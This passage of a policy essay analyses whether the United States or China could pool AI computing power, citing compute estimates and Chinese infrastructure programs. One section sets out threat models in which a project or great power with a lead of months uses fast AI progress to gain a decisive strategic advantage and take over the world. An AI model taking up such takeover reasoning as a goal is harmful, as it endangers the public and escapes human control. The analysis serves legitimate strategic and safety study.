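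China might also have more researchers, and this may matter more than the AI Futures Project thinks. The AI Futures Project supposes that China eventually gains two to four times as much research talent, but considers this nearly irrelevant because, in its model, a thousand times as much talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. If returns to talent diminish at a steady rate, however, those figures imply that four times as much talent speeds up progress 1.9-fold, about as much as quadrupling a project's compute would under the square-root formula used earlier. The advantage should fade as AI takes over the research, since a project's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run.

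China's pooled chips would also be less useful than their total suggests. By 何's figures, China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so an average chip there does about half as much work as one elsewhere, and a project would need to connect about twice as many to do the same job. About 224,000 of China's H100-equivalents are H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They are good at running finished models but poor at training new ones. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not repair large clusters of smuggled chips, and that nobody outside China knows how well Chinese-made chips perform in practice.

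The biggest experiments might be the hardest to match. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world. Scattered chips can handle small experiments, so this gap would make pooling less valuable than *R* suggests only if progress came to depend on very large experiments.

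### Whether a lead of a few months matters

Pooling compute might be enough for China even if it stayed slightly behind, provided that small leads matter little. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how much they matter. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected the coming decades to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Many people took this to mean that no single project would dominate. They expected that projects would trade and steal innovations from one another, that several would always be close to the front, and that the others could unite against any that pulled ahead.

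In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's description of the future but argued that it left at least a 30% chance of one project becoming able to take over the world. During the Industrial Revolution, new weapons quickly made old ones useless. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

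Kokotajlo also thought the lead would grow, because a secretive project could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own hidden ones. It would always know more than its rivals and so discover things faster. Spies would not become 100 times as effective just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later conceded in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this part of the argument was wrong, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of a project's progress comes from public discoveries, its lead in time shrinks.

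For example, if a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover 10 ideas a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. If the secret stock doubles to 60 while the rivals' pace rises to 100 a year, they need only about seven months. To keep its three-year lead, the project would need 300 secret ideas.

This correction helps the lagging country, since a slow takeoff with many contributors tends to shorten everyone's lead. But Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Share of compute is a rough guide to share of research. By that measure, OpenAI, with 14.5% of world compute, and a fully pooled China, with 10%, would both be well below 30%, while an American project with 50% would be far above it. On this view, the leading country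 risks losing most of its lead in a slow takeoff if its compute stays divided, but could make the lead decisive by pooling.

Christiano disagreed with Kokotajlo mostly about companies, but he wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as technology sped up. Neither view, then, gives a country much reason to think it would be safe in second place. Wang estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months, which is already within the range Kokotajlo thought could be decisive, though only if progress first became much faster.

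### Whether pooling by the United States would provoke China

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that the United States would protect its lead by pooling compute first. They expect combining the compute to speed up American research, but think other effects could cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might produce fewer new ideas without competitors. China might also respond by centralizing its own AI development, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States.

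The estimates for the end of 2026 indicate roughly how much a Chinese response would matter. The table shows *R* if the top American project has 14.5% or 50% of the world's compute and the top Chinese project has 2.5% or 10%.

| | China stays divided | China pools |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States stays divided | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| United States pools | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the United States pools alone, its top project goes from having about 6 times the compute of its Chinese rival to having 20 times. If China then pools too, the ratio falls to 5, wiping out the whole relative gain, much as Hadshar and Davidson fear. Both projects would also have several times as much compute as before, so takeoff would probably be faster and leave less time to make AI safe.

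However, the table also shows that the United States has a strong reason to pool if it expects China to, since staying divided would then leave *R* at 0.69 instead of 0.20. China does better by pooling whatever the United States does. Two governments that cared only about their relative position would therefore both pool, and would end up about where they started. An agreement not to pool could prevent this, but each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

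By the square-root formula, going from 14.5% to 50% of world compute would make software research almost 1.9 times as fast, even with no extra research labor. Bureaucracy would have to cut the merged project's productivity nearly in half to cancel that gain. A badly run merger could do that, but it seems less likely if the project only borrows other companies' chips and leaves their staff alone.

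Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project and the government behind it. They do not think it would make the United States much more likely to develop AGI first. But they hold these views tentatively, and say they could be wrong about China if it lacks the compute to compete or if the United States centralizes with surprising efficiency. Huawei's low output since then makes a Chinese compute shortage more likely, while Washington's slow progress on consolidation makes efficient centralization less likely.

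The length of takeoff affects how dangerous it would be to provoke China. A Chinese government that began a 12-month consolidation only after seeing an American one would finish too late in a nine-month takeoff, but would have plenty of time to respond in a three-year one. But China has faster ways to react than pooling its chips. Hadshar and Davidson mention that it might try harder to steal the American project's model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Either could happen within weeks, so an American government that pooled compute in a fast takeoff would need to protect the weights from the first day.

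## China's record of pooling compute

China is the obvious candidate to try to catch up by centralizing compute, and its government has been working since February 2022 to make scattered data centers act as one system. After almost five years, China has a market where thousands of businesses can rent computing power from many owners. There is no public evidence that the government has given one project most of the country's chips.

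### Eastern Data, Western Computing

The effort began with Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program to build data centers in inland regions with cheap power and use them to serve the crowded east. The government chose eight hub regions and ten clusters of data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the program's target as 300 EFLOPS nationwide in 2025, or 300 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

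The companies did move inland. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with more than 200 billion yuan of investment. Renewable electricity there costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and data takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing.

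It is harder to say whether the program met its capacity target. In June 2026, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing", the official term for AI capacity, up 177% in a year. That is seven times the 2025 target, but the two figures probably count operations at different precisions, and AI chips handle 8-bit and 16-bit numbers many times faster than 32-bit ones. The June figure equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents if it counts 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit ones. The 16-bit reading fits better with ChinaTalk's estimate that China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025.

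China has built data centers faster than it has filled them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found high vacancy in Chinese data centers alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Both can be true because the industry built many of its data halls for ordinary customers before the AI boom. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so an empty hall may lack the electricity and cooling for them. A government that pooled China's vacant data centers would therefore get a lot of floor space but few AI chips.

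### A national market for computing power

Chinese leaders formalized the national computing network in April 2026. It is part of the Six Networks program, which also covers water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. According to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026), China had never before put its biggest infrastructure projects under a single program.

Xinhua reports that by June 2026, China had finished more than 70 data links between computing hubs and major regions and had approved 17 regional nodes. A national platform is gradually connecting the systems of 31 provinces and regions. Its marketplace has more than 200 providers and 10,000 business users, though the number of users doesn't show how much computing they rent.

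The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) continues this work. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the network is meant to send work to underused data centers. The plan also gives Beijing more say over where local governments build, and encourages organizations to move from their own servers to public clouds. A Chinese state think tank puts cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States.

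Schaefer sees this as a response to American export controls. The state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips, but it can try to get more work out of the chips it has.

But keeping chips busier does not raise concentration. Suppose a hundred companies each use 1% of a country's chips, and the chips are busy half the time. If a rental network keeps them busy 80% of the time, the country gets 60% more work from the same chips, but its largest project still has only 1% of them. The network could lower concentration, since the government wants it to help small businesses. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes experiments with "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for these businesses.

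Owners in the rental network decide what to offer, and users pay for what they need. If the state ordered companies to pool compute, it would instead choose one project, and other companies would have to give up chips they were using.

The network would still make such an order easier to carry out. Officials need to know where the chips are, and in September 2026 the industry ministry announced at a conference that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. Software that sends many users' jobs to idle chips could also send one user's jobs to many sites, if officials gave that user priority. But the system seemed far from ready. At the same conference, the chief engineer of a state research academy said that policy attention had shifted from building data centers to whether anyone could find, schedule and use the computing power in them.

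### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The government may soon own many more AI data centers. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on June 9, 2026, that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The broad goal is to join scattered sites into one network by 2028.

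Bloomberg got these details from unnamed people who said the plan was at an early stage and could change. The planning agency and the finance ministry did not respond to questions. Reports in other outlets, such as The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, relay Bloomberg's account, so they do not confirm it independently. In September, the industry ministry published a blueprint with an official figure of 3.8 trillion yuan for all information infrastructure by the end of 2030. That makes spending on this scale more believable, but it does not confirm the data center plan.

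If it goes ahead, the plan would give the government chips that it could assign to one project without taking them from a private company. But it would not give the government most of China's compute, because private companies would probably still buy more than half of the new capacity. The plan would spend about $59 billion a year. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $80 billion at an annual rate. Some of that went to things other than AI, but the total also leaves out the largest spender, TikTok's owner ByteDance.

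Bloomberg also reported that it was unclear how the state network would work with private data centers. This is the most important part of the plan to settle for pooling, because a network without private companies' chips would leave out most of the firms that build China's leading models.

The table compares what the government aimed for with what it had by the latest date available.

| Program | Target | Result so far |
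|---|---|---|
| Eastern Data, Western Computing, from February 2022 | 300 EFLOPS in 2025, counted in 32-bit operations | Large inland clusters; high vacancy in data centers nationwide |
| National computing network, formalized in April 2026 | Scattered sites joined by 2028, according to Bloomberg | More than 70 links built and 17 nodes approved by June 2026 |
| Industry ministry's blueprint for 2026 to 2030 | 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 | 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026 |
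| State data center plan, June 2026 | About 2 trillion yuan over five years, with at least 80% Chinese technology | In early discussions when reported |

The ministry's capacity target is surprisingly modest. Reaching 9,800 EFLOPS from 2,185 in four and a half years requires growth of about 40% a year, while world AI compute has more than doubled every year. Officials either set a target they expect to beat easily or expect the chip shortage to last.

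### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek would be a natural choice to lead a national project. In June 2026 it closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that the deal valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion, making it China's most valuable AI start-up.

The Chinese state appears to own part of DeepSeek. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe the company as partially state-owned and write that its valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second funding round in October, worth nearly $16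 billion.

Owning part of a company falls far short of controlling it. The June investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang also led the round and repeatedly told investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence. If the October investors accepted similar terms, the state gained some influence and information but could not run the company through its shares. Beijing has other ways to put pressure on a Chinese founder that don't require shares.

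The money could still raise concentration somewhat. At the estimated cost of Huawei's data center in Horinger, $16 billion would pay for about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of the total that ChinaTalk estimated was in China at the end of 2025. DeepSeek would have to find the chips, though. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for Chinese customers.

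### Horinger and the search for a national project

A project with most of China's chips would probably leave visible traces, such as a few exceptionally large data centers. Researchers at Epoch AI looked for China's largest sites and studied in detail one of the top contenders, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

Cottier estimated the campus's power from satellite images. The number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI then worked out which Huawei chips were available when each building opened, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. It estimated that the campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

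That gives the earlier figure of about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so it could have anywhere from about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. By these figures, Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips inside China at the end of 2025.

Horinger also holds only a small part of China's compute. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and around 11% of them were at Horinger. Epoch AI found two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. If all three are about the same size, they hold roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of ChinaTalk's total. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a single fictional site holds 40% of China's compute.

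The campus has grown steadily but not at emergency speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working AI building to June 2025, 20 months later. Two more buildings had opened by August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth by the end of the year and projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. China can build faster. Everlyn and colleagues report that it routinely completes 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months.

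A secret project spread over many ordinary sites is harder to rule out, but it would have to take chips from companies whose customers would notice. ByteDance, for example, occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, and its chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. If the government took most of the country's chips, companies would struggle to keep services like Doubao running normally.

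Public information also suggests that China's AI chips are divided among companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. If the claim is true and the accelerators were Ascend 910Cs, Meituan had almost half as many as Horinger. A government trying to concentrate its best chips would be unlikely to give Meituan so many.

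### What slows pooling in China

Mixed hardware is the main technical obstacle to pooling compute. China has Nvidia chips and several generations of Huawei chips. In May 2026, a government agency cleared nine types of Chinese AI chips for wider use in sensitive industries, including models from Huawei, Alibaba and Moore Threads. This helps China do without Nvidia, but every additional type makes it harder to run one project on all of them.

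Software is also a problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Engineers at Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues much the same, describing Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Labs spend a lot of engineering time adapting models to them. The head of China Mobile named connecting different kinds of chips as one of the company's priorities, so state operators have not fully solved that problem either.

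Because of these problems, Chinese labs still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips abroad, which they use through foreign partners. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, relays a forecast that China's remote use of foreign clouds will grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure would match ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China could use at the end of 2025. The more Chinese labs rely on chips that Beijing cannot commandeer, the less a domestic pool would help whichever lab leads it.

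Local governments have reasons to keep data centers at home. According to Schaefer, they raced to build them to meet official targets, often without checking whether the local grid could cope or anyone needed the capacity. Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, and a mayor who gives the city's chips to a project in another province could do worse on at least the first three. Local officials therefore have good reason to join a network that brings in paying customers, and to delay when asked to hand over capacity for free.

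Companies have even more to lose. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 60 data center operators in China. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data center space, so an order to pool its chips would also affect its landlords. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would not willingly give a rival computing power they had just bought. In the second quarter of 2026, they all spent more cash than they brought in, the first time all three had done so, largely because they were investing heavily in AI.

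Firms also resist closer ties to the state because they want to protect their business abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but companies planning to expand abroad often refuse because state ownership could put off foreign customers and regulators. Chinese AI labs earn a growing share of their revenue outside China, so they would lose some of their fastest-growing business if they visibly merged into a national project.

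Underused data centers would add less compute to a national pool than their occupancy rates suggest. Racks in the Horinger area are reportedly about 76% occupied, but the empty ones contain no chips. The low rate of cloud use matters more, because state companies and agencies that keep their own servers spread chips across many small data centers, which use them less efficiently than the big cloud companies would. A national project would have to collect these chips a few hundred at a time or leave them out.

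### How fast Beijing could centralize

Some specialists think the party-state could move quickly once it decided to. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that artificial general intelligence is already a top priority in an increasingly centralized planning system. He cites Xi Jinping's instructions to the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the advantage in AI, and a national plan with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The city of Beijing called for pooling compute across several clouds as early as 2023.

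According to the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, China's hierarchical system can quickly align laws, permits and local trials when leaders consider an industry strategic. For example, driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, although American companies began experimenting with them years earlier. However, opening roads to these taxis creates business for everyone involved, whereas pooling chips takes something valuable from most participants.

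The state also has practical advantages. Its telecom companies own about a third of China's data center capacity, although much of that is unsuitable for AI. Officials could redirect a large part of the new chip supply through Huawei alone. Some labs, such as DeepSeek, already publish their model weights, so obtaining those would be no obstacle.

The record since 2022 is less impressive. More than four years passed between the launch of Eastern Data, Western Computing and the formal decision on a national network. If the government connects its scattered sites in 2028, the effort will have taken about six years. Users will then be able to rent capacity across the country, but that is still much less than pooling it. The Five-Year Plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners, even in state-funded projects, which a government preparing to merge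 those companies would be unlikely to do.

Even Johnson's evidence describes a centralized strategy that divides the work among many organizations and includes several competing projects. The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results into products.

China's slow record of pooling compute is weak evidence about what it could do in an emergency, because officials seem mostly to have been pursuing other goals. They wanted cheaper computing for ordinary businesses, development in poorer provinces and less dependence on American suppliers, and they made real progress on all three. The American car industry's slow rearmament in 1941 was a similarly poor guide to what it did after Pearl Harbor. The record is better evidence about the physical conditions an emergency effort would start from, because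 an order from Xi would not make nine kinds of chips run the same software.

So the Chinese government would probably save time mainly on the legal stage. The unprepared government in the earlier illustration needed two months to get a right to the assets, and China might need only weeks. It would still have to do the technical work, and the cautious engineering schedule allowed nine months to get most of the pooled chips running. China would therefore need roughly ten months from the decision, which would take up most of a one-year takeoff but be manageable in a three-year one. A lead lab that already ran its models on Huawei chips could get useful work from part of the pool much earlier.

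Sending new chips to one project would avoid most of the conflict with existing owners. Official capacity grew 2.77-fold in the year to June 2026. If that growth was real and not partly the result of better counting, a project that had received every new chip since June 2025 would have held about 64% of the official total within a year. At the 40% annual growth that the 2030 target implies, the same policy would give a project only 28% after one year and about half after two. Beijing would then have to choose between waiting and taking chips that its largest companies were already using.
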